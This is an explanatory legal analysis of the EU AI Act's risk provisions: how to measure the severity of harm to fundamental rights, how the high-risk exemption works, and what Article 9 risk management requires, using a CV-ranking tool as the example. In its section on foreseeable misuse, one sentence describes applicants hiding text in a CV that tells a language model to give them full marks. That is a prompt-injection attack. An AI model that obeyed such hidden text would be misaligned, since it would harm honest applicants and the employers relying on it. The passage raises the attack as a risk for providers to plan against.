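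A yes-or-no approach is difficult to reconcile with Article 3(2) of the AI Act, which includes severity in its definition of risk. A provider that has found twenty possible breaches also has to decide which to deal with first. Yeung and Bygrave accept that some violations are worse than others, and suggest judging them by culpability, scale and magnitude. For example, reading one private letter is less serious than reading five years of diaries. Malgieri and Santos would leave out culpability, because the intruder's intentions affect the fine but not the extent of the intrusion.

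Malgieri and Santos separate violations from interferences. A right is either violated or not, but an interference can be slight or grave, and only some interferences are violations. For example, they say that staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes very slightly with the stranger's private life. Filming the stranger there is worse, filming through a living-room window is worse still, and they rank filming someone in the toilet among the gravest intrusions.

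European courts already distinguish between more and less serious interferences with fundamental rights. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court of Justice considered laws requiring telephone companies to retain their customers' traffic and location data. It found the interference so serious that only the fight against serious crime could justify it. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), the Spanish police wanted to know who owned the SIM cards used in a stolen phone. The court considered this interference less serious and allowed it for ordinary crime as well. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it referred to "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

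The case law is good evidence that interferences with a right come in degrees, but it answers less well Yeung and Bygrave's deeper worry about trading rights against each other. The judges compared the interference in each case with the reason for it, and they used very few grades of severity. A provider that multiplies severity by the number of people affected assumes that one serious interference equals ten mild ones, which the judges did not hold. The case law therefore supports ranking interferences with the same right, but gives much less support for adding them up.

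### Malgieri and Santos's parameters

Malgieri and Santos complain that many assessment methods define severity by "gravity", "intensity" or "magnitude", which are mostly synonyms for it. They propose three groups of more concrete parameters, which the questions in the last column apply to the CV tool.

| Group | What the assessor examines | Questions about the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | How seriously the law treats the breach, its duration and extent, whether it is reversible, how many rules it breaks | Does the tool break anti-discrimination law? For how long, and in how many councils? |
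| Subjective | How society, the affected group and individuals perceive the breach | What do disabled applicants think of a tool that marks people down for gaps in employment? |
| Real-life effects | Lost money and time, number of people affected, reversibility, well-being | How much income do rejected applicants lose? Can the council reopen the competition? |

The law sometimes ranks breaches. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the maximum fine for poor record-keeping is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures double for a breach of the basic principles of data processing. But lawmakers also set fines to deter companies, so the amounts are only a rough guide to how badly a breach affects people.

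Counting the broken rules can also mislead. A company that does not tell people they can withdraw their consent infringes at least four provisions of the GDPR. All four serve the same purpose, so the breach is hardly four times as severe as breaking one of them.

The parameters themselves have the same problem. Duration, reversibility and the number of people affected appear under both the objective parameters and the real-life effects, and Malgieri and Santos concede that the boundary between the two is not always clear. They suggest rating each parameter as low, medium or high, but a provider that added up its ratings could count one fact twice. They insist that a human must judge the interference as a whole after rating the parameters. Two careful assessors may still disagree, but an authority could see which parameter they disagree about.

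The subjective group is the hardest to use in an assessment before release, because nobody yet knows which individuals the system will affect. Malgieri and Santos recommend asking people who resemble them, or organisations that represent them. A provider could do this for a recruitment tool at moderate cost, but it would be much harder for a system that affects people who never use it, such as the targets of hate speech on a platform they have not joined.

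### Ordinal scales

A scale of low, medium, high and very high is ordinal, meaning that it ranks harms without fixing the distance between them. Gasiola and colleagues recommend such scales because harm to fundamental rights has no unit of measurement. Whenever a court decides that data protection outweighs the freedom to conduct a business in a particular case, it reveals part of a ranking, and from many cases an observer could infer how the court weighs different factors.

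A provider can learn from past judgments which interferences with fundamental rights courts take seriously, but it cannot derive a complete ranking of rights from them, because the order can change from case to case. Ferrigno and colleagues point out that two rights may conflict in one use of AI and be compatible in another, and that a general order of priority among rights is difficult to defend.

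The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero developed one of the best-known ordinal models and adapts it to the AI Act in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). The model derives severity from two ratings. Gravity covers the intensity, consequences and duration of the harm, and effort describes how hard it is for the victim to overcome the harm and reverse its effects. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant for a permanent post. The gravity may be high whatever happens next. The effort is low if the council notices within a week and invites the applicant after all, but very high if someone else has already signed the contract.

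Mantelero leaves the choice of ratings to experts who know the case law, and regards the results as ranges of risk. Malgieri and Santos agree that assessors need experts, but object that the experts have no detailed guidance. They also worry that political choices could pass for scientific expertise.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, published HUDERIA, its own method for AI systems, in 2024. Under HUDERIA, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its reversibility. The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights use much the same criteria. Mantelero's model, by contrast, includes the proportion of people exposed in the likelihood. A provider that took its severity rating from HUDERIA and its likelihood rating from Mantelero would count the number of people twice.

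Measuring scope only by the number of people affected can also obscure who they are. In another example from the Danish Institute, a digital product has three harmful effects, each affecting five people out of a hundred. Three separate scope ratings would not show who these people are or whether they are the same five each time. If they are the same five, and all of them are women who defend human rights, the product may be part of a campaign of persecution.

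Ordinal ratings become riskier when an assessor does arithmetic with them. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* presents FRIAct, a model that combines a questionnaire with a matrix. For each right in the EU Charter, the assessor scores severity and probability and calculates the "impact significance". Scoring each right separately at least keeps a good result on privacy from cancelling out a bad one on discrimination.

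When a method multiplies ordinal scores, the ranking of harms can depend on the numbers assigned to each level. Suppose the severity and probability scales both run from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). A harm of very high severity and low probability scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a harm of medium severity and high probability scores 2 × 3 = 6. Now suppose the assessor numbers the severity levels 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, on the grounds that each is twice as bad as the last. The order of the levels is the same, but the first harm now scores 8 and the second still scores 6. A provider that uses such a method should explain why it chose its numbers and check whether different numbers would change the ranking.

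### Risk scenarios

The same error can ruin one person and merely annoy another, a difference that a severity rating for "discrimination" hides. Claudio Novelli and co-authors therefore assess concrete scenarios, using a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Ferrigno and colleagues, who build on this work, describe the model's four main factors: the hazard itself, exposure (what the hazard might affect), vulnerability (whatever makes people more susceptible) and response (the measures that counteract the risk). For example, a flood of the same height does more damage in a poor district with no dyke than in a rich one with a good dyke.

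Ferrigno and colleagues apply the factors to a system that helps judges estimate whether an offender will reoffend. The hazards are the system's opacity and poor or misused training data, which together can produce discrimination. The exposed principles include equality, transparency, the right to a defence and the rule that punishment depends on personal guilt. Ethnicity, poverty and lack of education can make a defendant more vulnerable. The response consists of safeguards in how courts govern and use the system. External risks include unclear rules about who is liable for a mistake.

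The assessor first estimates the size of the risk, which depends on the likelihood and severity of harm. Likelihood rises with the hazards and falls with effective responses, while severity depends on the intensity of the hazard, the sensitivity of what is exposed and the vulnerability of the people affected. The assessor then weighs the risk against the system's benefits. The recidivism tool might pass if it clearly helped judges and had strong safeguards, but it might fail if the harm to defendants was much greater than the benefit.

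This method has the advantage of showing where an assessor can intervene. Better training data would reduce the hazard, and a lawyer who explains the score to the defendant would strengthen the response. The method also directs attention to the people least able to defend themselves, whom an average over all defendants would hide.

It is incomplete as a measurement of severity, though. Ferrigno and colleagues give no scale for the intensity of a hazard or the sensitivity of a right. They are also inconsistent about what is exposed. In the recidivism example, legal principles such as equality are exposed, but in the two-step method, the AI system and its applications are. An assessor who followed the second description might rate damage to the software instead of damage to the defendant.

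Their logical notation has a similar gap. In one example, a university uses AI to allocate scholarships. A system that requires students' consent and stores little data promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity. One that works without consent and considers only low income promotes social assistance but demotes privacy, and one based only on academic performance promotes merit but also demotes privacy. The comparison shows that each design sacrifices something, but not how much privacy the students lose, so it cannot distinguish a system that reads their tax returns from one that reads their entire email accounts.

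### Alexy's weight formula

The legal philosopher Robert Alexy went further and put numbers on the conflict between two rights. His formula, which he set out in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), is meant to describe how constitutional courts reason:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously a measure interferes with one right, and I₂ is how seriously the competing right would suffer without the measure. A light interference counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. A₁ and A₂ are the abstract weights of the two rights, meaning their importance apart from the case. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the assumptions behind each side, scored as 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The first right prevails if W is greater than 1, and the competing right if W is less than 1.

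Suppose the provider of the CV tool wants to record applicants' disabilities so that it can test the tool for bias. This could interfere seriously with their privacy (4), for instance if employers gained access to the records, but it is only plausible that they would (1/2). Without the records, equal treatment would suffer moderately (2), and the provider is certain of this (1). If both rights have the same abstract weight, it cancels out:

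W = (4 × 1/2) / (2 × 1) = 1

The result is a tie, because the doubt about the privacy harm offsets its greater seriousness. In constitutional law, Alexy leaves such ties to the legislature's discretion. A provider would need more evidence or some other reason for its decision. If a security test proved that employers could reach the records, R₁ would rise to 1 and W to 2, so privacy would prevail. If the test made access look very unlikely, R₁ might fall to 1/4 and W to 0.5, and equal treatment would prevail.

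Alexy doubles the values from one level to the next because he thinks further interference with a right becomes harder to justify the more the right has already been restricted. This is plausible, but the result of the example depends on it. With values of 1, 2 and 3, the same example gives W = (3 × 1/2) / (2 × 1) = 0.75, so equal treatment prevails instead of tying.

The formula is also open to risk hacking. A provider could skip the security test, leave R₁ at 1/4, and get a result in its favour. A court would normally hear from the other side, but an applicant has no part in the provider's risk assessment.

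The formula's main use is to make an assessor write down each judgement separately so that others can dispute it. Because it compares two rights rather than measuring a single risk, a provider would still need one of the other methods to assess the severity required by Article 3(2). Whether an interference is acceptable is a further legal question.

### Who must make a fundamental rights impact assessment

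Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge has to determine them. If they are right, a harmonised standard could not end these disputes by prescribing one severity scale. They also note that the Commission's request to the standards organisations did not expressly include a standard on fundamental rights. They do think standards can encourage good practice. A standard could, for example, specify which groups providers should consult and which parameters they should record, and leave the severity rating to them.

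The provider is also unaware of much of the context when it sells the system. It may not know that a particular council receives many applications from refugees with gaps in their employment, or that the council's staff never overrule the tool. The deployer is better placed to know this, which is a good reason for the separate fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. The Commission's original proposal did not include this assessment, and Mantelero describes it as an achievement of the European Parliament, which secured it as part of a compromise.

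The duty under Article 27 falls on public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers. It covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except AI for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. A hospital that uses AI in a medical device has no such duty if the system is high-risk only because of the product law. Organisations outside the scope of Article 27 could still use Mantelero's model voluntarily.

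As adopted in 2024, Article 27 requires the deployer to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information from the provider;
- how it will carry out human oversight; and
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

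Under Article 27, a council with a CV tool would have to name disabled applicants as a group, explain how the tool could harm them and state who will deal with their complaints. But the article contains no severity scale. Malgieri and Santos note that it refers to the "impact" on fundamental rights as well as to risks of harm. Impact is broader, and could include an interference with a right that causes no identifiable harm.

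In similar cases, the deployer may rely on its earlier assessments or on one by the provider, but it must update the assessment if any of the listed information changes. Where a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR already covers part of what is required, the new assessment complements it. This saves work, but a deployer that reuses an old assessment may also carry over a severity rating made for different people. For example, a council that first used the tool to hire accountants should not assume that the tool's errors are equally harmful to applicants for low-paid cleaning jobs.

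The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results by submitting the completed template. An authority can exempt the deployer from notification when it has exceptionally allowed a system onto the market without a conformity assessment, for example for reasons of public security. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval or set a level of severity above which it must abandon its plans. The GDPR is stricter in this respect, since an organisation that cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

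People affected by the system have a smaller role than Parliament wanted. Its 2023 draft would have given equality bodies, consumer organisations and others six weeks to comment on an assessment, but negotiators removed this. A deployer can still consult them voluntarily, and if it does not, it will struggle to judge how applicants perceive a harm.

### The template and the evidence so far

The Act requires the AI Office to develop the template as a questionnaire, and the draft is still open for comment. A common form will make it easier for authorities to compare assessments, and small councils will not have to design their own. Mantelero criticizes assessments that consist only of a questionnaire. A deployer can answer every question and still have no reasoned estimate of how severe a harm is. Mantelero (2025) therefore calls for a lean model that combines expert evaluation with the participation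 of the people whose rights are at stake.

Deployers who want to practise already have some material. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. It is mainly for public authorities. In Catalonia, Mantelero led a working group of data protection officers that developed an assessment model for AI. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, Mantelero stresses the need to apply the model to real cases. APDCAT has published a guide to the model with examples of its use.

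There is little evidence yet on how well such assessments work. Companies have long assessed the human rights effects of projects such as mines, but Mantelero warns that AI requires a different approach and that experience with it is limited. Worked examples can show that a method is usable, but to find out whether its severity ratings are reliable, researchers would have to give the same case to several independent teams, compare their ratings, and later check whether the predicted harms occurred. That check will take time, because deployers do not have to carry out assessments under Article 27 until December 2027.

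## Deciding whether a listed system is high-risk

The provider of a CV tool first decides whether the tool is high-risk. A council using the tool has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment only if it is high-risk. If the provider concludes that it is not, the provider also avoids the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, including risk management.

The provider begins by comparing the tool's intended purpose with Annex III. The annex names eight broad areas, such as employment and education, but covers only the specific uses listed under each. For recruitment, these include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a disclaimer forbidding such uses does not help if the provider's marketing encourages them.

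A system with a listed use is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). The exemption does not cover products under Annex I.

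### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification (datalawgy, *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The Commission published a draft on 19 May (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), it extended the consultation to 23 July and intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by 5 December.

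Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But under Article 80, authorities must use them when they check a provider's classification, so a provider that departs from them will need good reasons.

### The four conditions

To be exempt, a system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the draft guidelines.

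| Condition | Meets the condition | Does not qualify for the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews around people's calendars | Sorting documents into "useful" and "less useful" |
| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | Looking for deviations by evaluating recruiters' personal characteristics |
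| (d) It prepares for an assessment | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the case |

The European Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Under condition (b), for example, an improvement must not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. A tool could correct the grammar of a rejection letter but not replace the reason for the rejection.

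Condition (c) allows a system more influence, since officials may revise a decision after the system reveals a discrepancy. But they must have completed their own assessment first, and the system may only compare it with earlier decisions. Someone must then properly review the case before changing the decision.

Small differences in design can change the result. The Commission would exempt a tool that turns tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter into a job description. But a tool that selects the required qualifications itself is high-risk, because they help determine who gets the job.

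### A test of the task

The Commission treats the four conditions as the whole test for the exemption. If a system meets one of them, its provider does not have to assess separately whether it poses a significant risk, and some risk may remain. The provider cannot obtain the exemption by showing that harm is unlikely or mild if the system meets none of the conditions.

Gasiola and colleagues instead describe the decision under Article 6(3) as a concrete risk assessment by the provider or deployer, and the four conditions as indications that a significant risk is absent. The article's wording supports the Commission's reading, because it applies the exemption where any of the conditions is fulfilled. But the Commission adds that providers must interpret the conditions in light of the general requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. A provider therefore has to consider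 what its system contributes to a decision, but does not have to estimate how often the system errs or how badly its errors affect people.

Human review alone does not change a system's classification. A tool that recommends rejecting job applicants still influences the outcome, even if a recruiter must approve every rejection. The European Commission points out that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

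### The rule on profiling

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. AI systems always process data automatically, so the provider only has to check whether its system uses personal data to evaluate people.

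Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if the system draws no conclusions about them. The Commission also gives the example of a customs system that uses container numbers, routes and payment methods to find suspicious goods, which is not profiling because the system evaluates consignments rather than a person.

The rule protects recruiters as well as applicants. A system that looks for departures from a company's hiring policy could meet condition (c), but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct interviews.

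### Duplicate CVs and ranked candidates

Suppose a provider sells the council two separate tools, one that finds duplicate CVs and one that ranks candidates. The Act's preamble lists detecting duplicates as a narrow procedural task. The Commission gives no example with CVs, but it would exempt a tool that marks exact duplicates in visa files if the tool does not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, or judge anyone's credibility. A tool that marks identical CVs for a clerk would very likely be exempt too. It processes personal data but does not profile the applicants, because it does not evaluate them.

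The answer is less clear if the tool deletes CVs. Nobody loses anything when it removes a second copy of the same file, but a tool that looks for near-duplicates might mistake a father and son with the same name and address for one applicant. If it processes 100,000 applications a year and wrongly deletes 1 in 2,000, it deletes 50 before a recruiter has read them. The visa example suggests that such a tool would fail the condition, because it removes documents from view. The provider could avoid the problem by marking suspected duplicates and leaving the deletion to staff.

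The ranking tool is high-risk. The European Commission describes a system that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores, a list of the top five candidates or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can overrule it, but they use its scores as a primary basis for their decision. Condition (a) does not apply because scoring applicants is a value judgement. Conditions (b) and (c) require a completed human activity or assessment, and there is none. Condition (d) does not apply because the tool itself evaluates the candidates. The tool also profiles them, which alone would make it high-risk.

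If the provider combines the two tools into one system whose joint outputs materially influence who gets an interview, the whole system is high-risk. The duplicate finder keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the ranking. For the same reason, a provider cannot divide a ranking tool into small procedural steps and exempt each one, which prevents one form of risk hacking.

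Two other examples in the draft are harder to reconcile. The Commission would exempt a tool that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. But it considers a tool high-risk if the tool searches CV databases for criteria set by recruiters, such as years of experience, and generates a shortlist. A recruiter who searches the first database for people with five years' experience also gets a list of names, and may never look at the others. The difference may be that the recruiter makes the selection in the first case, but the Commission does not explain this. It also says the first tool performs a narrow procedural task, but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The final guidelines would be more useful if they corrected this inconsistency and explained how searching differs from filtering.

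### Documenting and registering an exemption

According to the European Commission, the assessment that a provider must document under Article 6(4) should state the system's intended purpose and explain why it falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. The list does not include an estimate of the probability or severity of harm.

The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty for exempt systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, keeps the duty on the grounds that registration is crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

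However, the European Parliament and Council have shortened the entry by deleting points 7 and 9 from the list of required information in Section B of Annex VIII. Point 7 was a short summary of the provider's reasons for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 was a list of the member states where it was available. Providers must still state which condition they rely on, but they no longer have to explain there why the system meets it. An authority can ask for the full assessment, but Article 6(4) does not give a rejected applicant that right. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy a system, and a local council could also ask to see the assessment before signing the contract.

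A provider that concludes its system has no listed use does not have to document or register anything under these rules. This gives a provider whose system is near the boundary of Annex III a reason to argue that the system falls outside it instead of claiming the exemption.

### Parliament's dropped definition of significant risk

Parliament's 2023 negotiating text would have required providers to assess the risk themselves. A system with a listed use would have been high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk", judged by its severity, intensity, probability, duration and whom it could affect. A provider that saw no such risk would have had to notify the national authority, which would have had three months to object.

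Parliament's test could have led to different results. Suppose a sports club uses a ranking tool once a year to hire three summer assistants. Under Parliament's test, the provider could have argued that the harm was brief and affected few people, but under the final Act the tool is just as high-risk as one that ranks a million applicants. The tool that deletes near-duplicates might have been judged more strictly under Parliament's test, because the 50 lost applications would have counted against it however narrow its task was.

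Parliament's definition was closer to the meaning of risk in Article 3(2), and the notification would have involved an authority early. But providers, with an obvious interest in a low result, would have had to measure severity and probability without a prescribed method, and authorities would have had three months to examine their estimates. The adopted test is easier to check because an official can usually tell from a product description whether a tool ranks people, but not how much harm its errors cause.

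### How the Commission can change the list

The Commission must weigh risk when it changes Annex III. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The table sorts the factors in Article 7(2) by whether they relate to the severity or probability of harm. The Act does not sort them, and some relate to both.

| Factor in Article 7(2) | Bears mainly on | What it could mean for CV-ranking tools |
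|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Both | Whether the tool selects people or only gives them advice |
| Extent of use | Probability | How many employers use such tools |
| Nature and amount of data | Severity | Whether CVs reveal an illness or religion |
| Autonomy and human override | Probability | Whether recruiters can correct a bad ranking |
| Harm so far and documented concerns | Probability | Complaints about discrimination |
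| Intensity, number of people and effect on particular groups | Severity | Whether errors mostly affect disabled applicants |
| Dependence on the outcome | Severity | Whether applicants can opt out of the ranking |
| Imbalance of power and vulnerability | Both | Whether applicants can afford to challenge an employer |
| Reversibility | Severity | Whether the job is still vacant |
| Size and likelihood of benefits | Neither | Faster or fairer hiring |
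| Existing EU law on redress and prevention | Both | Protection under anti-discrimination law |

An imbalance of power affects both the severity and the likelihood of harm. An applicant who urgently needs work suffers more from a wrongful rejection. The same applicant may be afraid to complain, so the error goes unnoticed and is more likely to happen again. The extent of use and the number of people affected overlap, so the Commission could easily count a system's wide use twice. Because the Commission also considers benefits, it can leave a useful system off the list despite some danger.

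The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. Parliament or the Council can block any change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

The Commission must review the list every year. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it concluded in a report of 22 May 2026 that changes would be premature, partly because the classification guidelines were still unfinished. It is monitoring therapy chatbots and AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, among other things. Malware tools hardly fit any of the eight areas, so Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to cover them.

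### Fixed categories and legal certainty

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation, but argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that important provisions of the Act do not follow this approach. He objects, among other things, that lawmakers fixed the risk categories in advance instead of having the risks and benefits weighed case by case.

Two job-matching tools in the draft guidelines support this objection to some extent. A tool that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, but a similar tool that jobseekers use themselves falls outside Annex III, because they control it and the employer does not. Either tool could steer women towards lower-paid jobs. The agency's tool may have more influence, because it can also determine which candidates the agency refers to employers, but the two tools can be classified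 without comparing their risks.

The objection goes too far if it means that nobody weighs risk. Gasiola and colleagues explain that lawmakers assessed risk in the abstract when they drew up the categories, and that the requirements for high-risk systems are scaled to the actual risk. The sports club's tool is still high-risk, but its provider may be able to comply with simpler measures than the provider of a tool that ranks a million people.

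Fixed categories also let a small firm know that its ranking tool is high-risk before it has collected any test data, and the classification is the same in every member state. According to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission's guidelines will add to this legal certainty. But that certainty is limited, because the part of the draft on Annex III is almost 150 pages long and the Commission often says only that a system "could" or "may" qualify for the exemption.

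A fixed list is still the better choice for this first decision, because under a case-by-case test a provider could use its own estimate of the risk to avoid the rules that require it to assess risk properly. However, a fixed list imposes unnecessary duties on providers of some harmless systems and leaves out some harmful ones. The Commission can partly correct this by changing the list, and it can also amend the four conditions.

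### When an authority disagrees

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system's classification against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office does this instead.

If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it requires the provider to bring the system into compliance and may set a deadline. The provider must correct every copy it has made available in the EU. Under this article, a provider that made an honest mistake faces a fine only if it misses the deadline, but one that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements can be fined even if it then complies. The authority would have to show that the provider intended to avoid them, which is easier if, for example, the provider describes the system as a sorting aid in its file but promises customers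 the five best candidates in its sales brochure.

Authorities may use the EU database to choose which systems to check. Because the Omnibus removed the summary of reasons, they will usually have to request the assessment to judge whether an exemption is sound. A wrong classification also affects the deployer. A council that bought a wrongly exempted CV tool may have used it for years without the fundamental rights impact assessment it should have done first.

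## Identifying, estimating and testing risks before market entry

Once a provider knows that its CV-ranking tool is high-risk, Article 9 requires it to establish, apply and document a risk management system, and to keep it up to date for as long as the tool is in use. "System" here means a way of working rather than software. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the full wording of these duties, which the Omnibus did not change.

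Articles 10 to 15 already deal with hazards that most AI systems share, such as unsuitable data and weak security. A tool can meet all those requirements and still harm people because of the way employers use it. Article 9 requires the provider to look for such risks in four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when deployers use the system as intended.
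2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that come to light through post-market monitoring.
4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks.

The provider has to repeat these steps because a measure that removes one risk can create another. Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process", so a single round just before release would not be enough. A provider would need at least one round early in development, when the design is still easy to change, and another before release.

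Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks from all the steps, including the risks of misuse, as far as technically feasible. The fourth step is less clear, because it refers only to risks from the first step, which mentions intended use but not misuse. A provider could argue from this that it must estimate the risks of misuse but need not act on them. That argument is weak, both because of Article 9(5) and because no one can estimate the risk of a misuse without identifying it first.

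### The draft standard for Article 9

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, is the draft of the planned standard on risk management. CEN and CENELEC sent it to their national members for comment on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the due date. The draft's catalogue entry lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. In Germany, the public could comment until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). According to a warning on the cover, the draft is not a European Standard and may change without notice.

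A provider that follows the draft gets no presumption of conformity. If CEN and CENELEC publish the final version on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have about eight months to apply it before the high-risk rules start.

In the meantime, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking compliance with Article 9 against existing international standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and the general standard ISO 31000. ISO 31000 helps organisations manage risks to their own objectives, so a provider that relies on it could end up listing lawsuits and lost customers instead of harms to job applicants. CEN-CENELEC state that their draft is not for managing risks to organisations themselves.

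The draft standard takes its definitions of hazard and risk from a general guide to product safety, its risk management file from the standard for medical devices, and much of its testing vocabulary from software engineering. Its main addition to this older material is fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the AI standard must cover these rights whatever approach its drafters take, because the Act covers them.

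That paper also lists prEN 18283, the planned standard on bias, as a normative reference of prEN 18228, so anyone who follows the risk management standard would also have to follow parts of the bias standard. The May draft lists only the planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. If this does not change, the provider of a CV tool, for which bias is probably the main hazard, will have to find bias tests elsewhere.

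### From hazard to harm

The draft's method links a hazard to a harm through a risk scenario and a hazardous situation. The table applies this method to an illustrative CV-ranking tool that will process 200,000 applications a year. Its definitions of hazard, hazardous situation and harm follow the draft's, while "risk scenario" has its ordinary meaning.

| Link | Meaning | CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
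| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The training data include few successful applicants with long career breaks |
| Risk scenario | The events that lead from the hazard to people | A woman who was ill for three years applies, and the tool treats the gap as a lack of experience |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people to the hazard | The recruiter works down the ranking, and her name is near the bottom |
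| Harm | Injury to health or interference with fundamental rights | The recruiter rejects her without reading her CV, and she loses a fair chance because of her illness |

The provider can intervene at any of the first three links. It can improve the training data, change how the tool treats gaps, or make sure recruiters also read some of the low-ranked CVs.

*AI Risk Management* counts an interference with a fundamental right as harm even if the person loses nothing by it and never finds out. If the CV tool infers an illness from every long career break, it therefore harms each applicant who took one by interfering with their privacy. The provider cannot dismiss this harm as improbable and has to judge how severe it is.

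The draft is narrower on damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure, which counts only if it can injure people's health or interfere with their rights. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act also refers to risks to democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. This limit hardly matters for a CV tool, but a provider of AI for a power station could follow the draft and leave pollution that harms no identifiable person out of its risk assessment.

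### Known risks and foreseeable misuse

The Act does not define "known" or "reasonably foreseeable". "Known" should include whatever a reasonable search would reveal, such as entries in incident databases, press reports and research on similar tools. If it covered only what the provider's staff already knew, a careless provider would have fewer duties than a careful one. It is harder to say when a provider may stop looking for risks that have not yet caused harm. A sensible rule is that the search should be more thorough when the possible harm is worse. The provider of the CV tool should certainly consider whether the tool treats disabled people worse, but it need not imagine every unusual file format.

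Under the draft, the provider starts with the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, then examines the system's risk-related characteristics, and then identifies the hazards and the situations they lead to. This order helps because each use exposes different people to risk. If a hiring tool is intended for office jobs, the provider will look for different hazards than if councils also use it to hire lifeguards.

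*AI Risk Management* specifies that misuse can be intentional or unintentional and that the provider must consider all relevant types of user. Misuse can also arise from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A recruiter might unintentionally misuse the CV tool by applying last year's settings to a new vacancy. An applicant might deliberately hide text in a CV that tells a language model to award full marks, or have a chatbot copy the wording of the job advertisement. The applicant's misuse harms honest applicants by pushing them down the ranking.

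*Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, concludes that it is generally not feasible to automate these risk assessments, because the sources and types of risk differ from system to system. It also notes that developers have to know the relevant risks before they can apply many engineering practices properly. For example, an engineer needs to know which groups a tool might harm to choose a sensible bias test.

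### The limit in Article 9(3)

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this limit, which the Council proposed during the negotiations.

The limit exists because a provider does not control everything its customers do. The provider of the CV tool cannot stop a manager from ignoring the ranking and giving the job to a friend. But it could make recruiters less likely to trust the ranking too much, by showing the reasons for each position or by hiding the ranking until the recruiter has read a sample of CVs, so it must assess that risk.

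A provider can decide whether it is able to reduce a risk only after identifying and analysing it. The provider should therefore record which risks it excludes and why. Otherwise, an authority cannot tell whether the provider excluded a risk for good reason or overlooked it.

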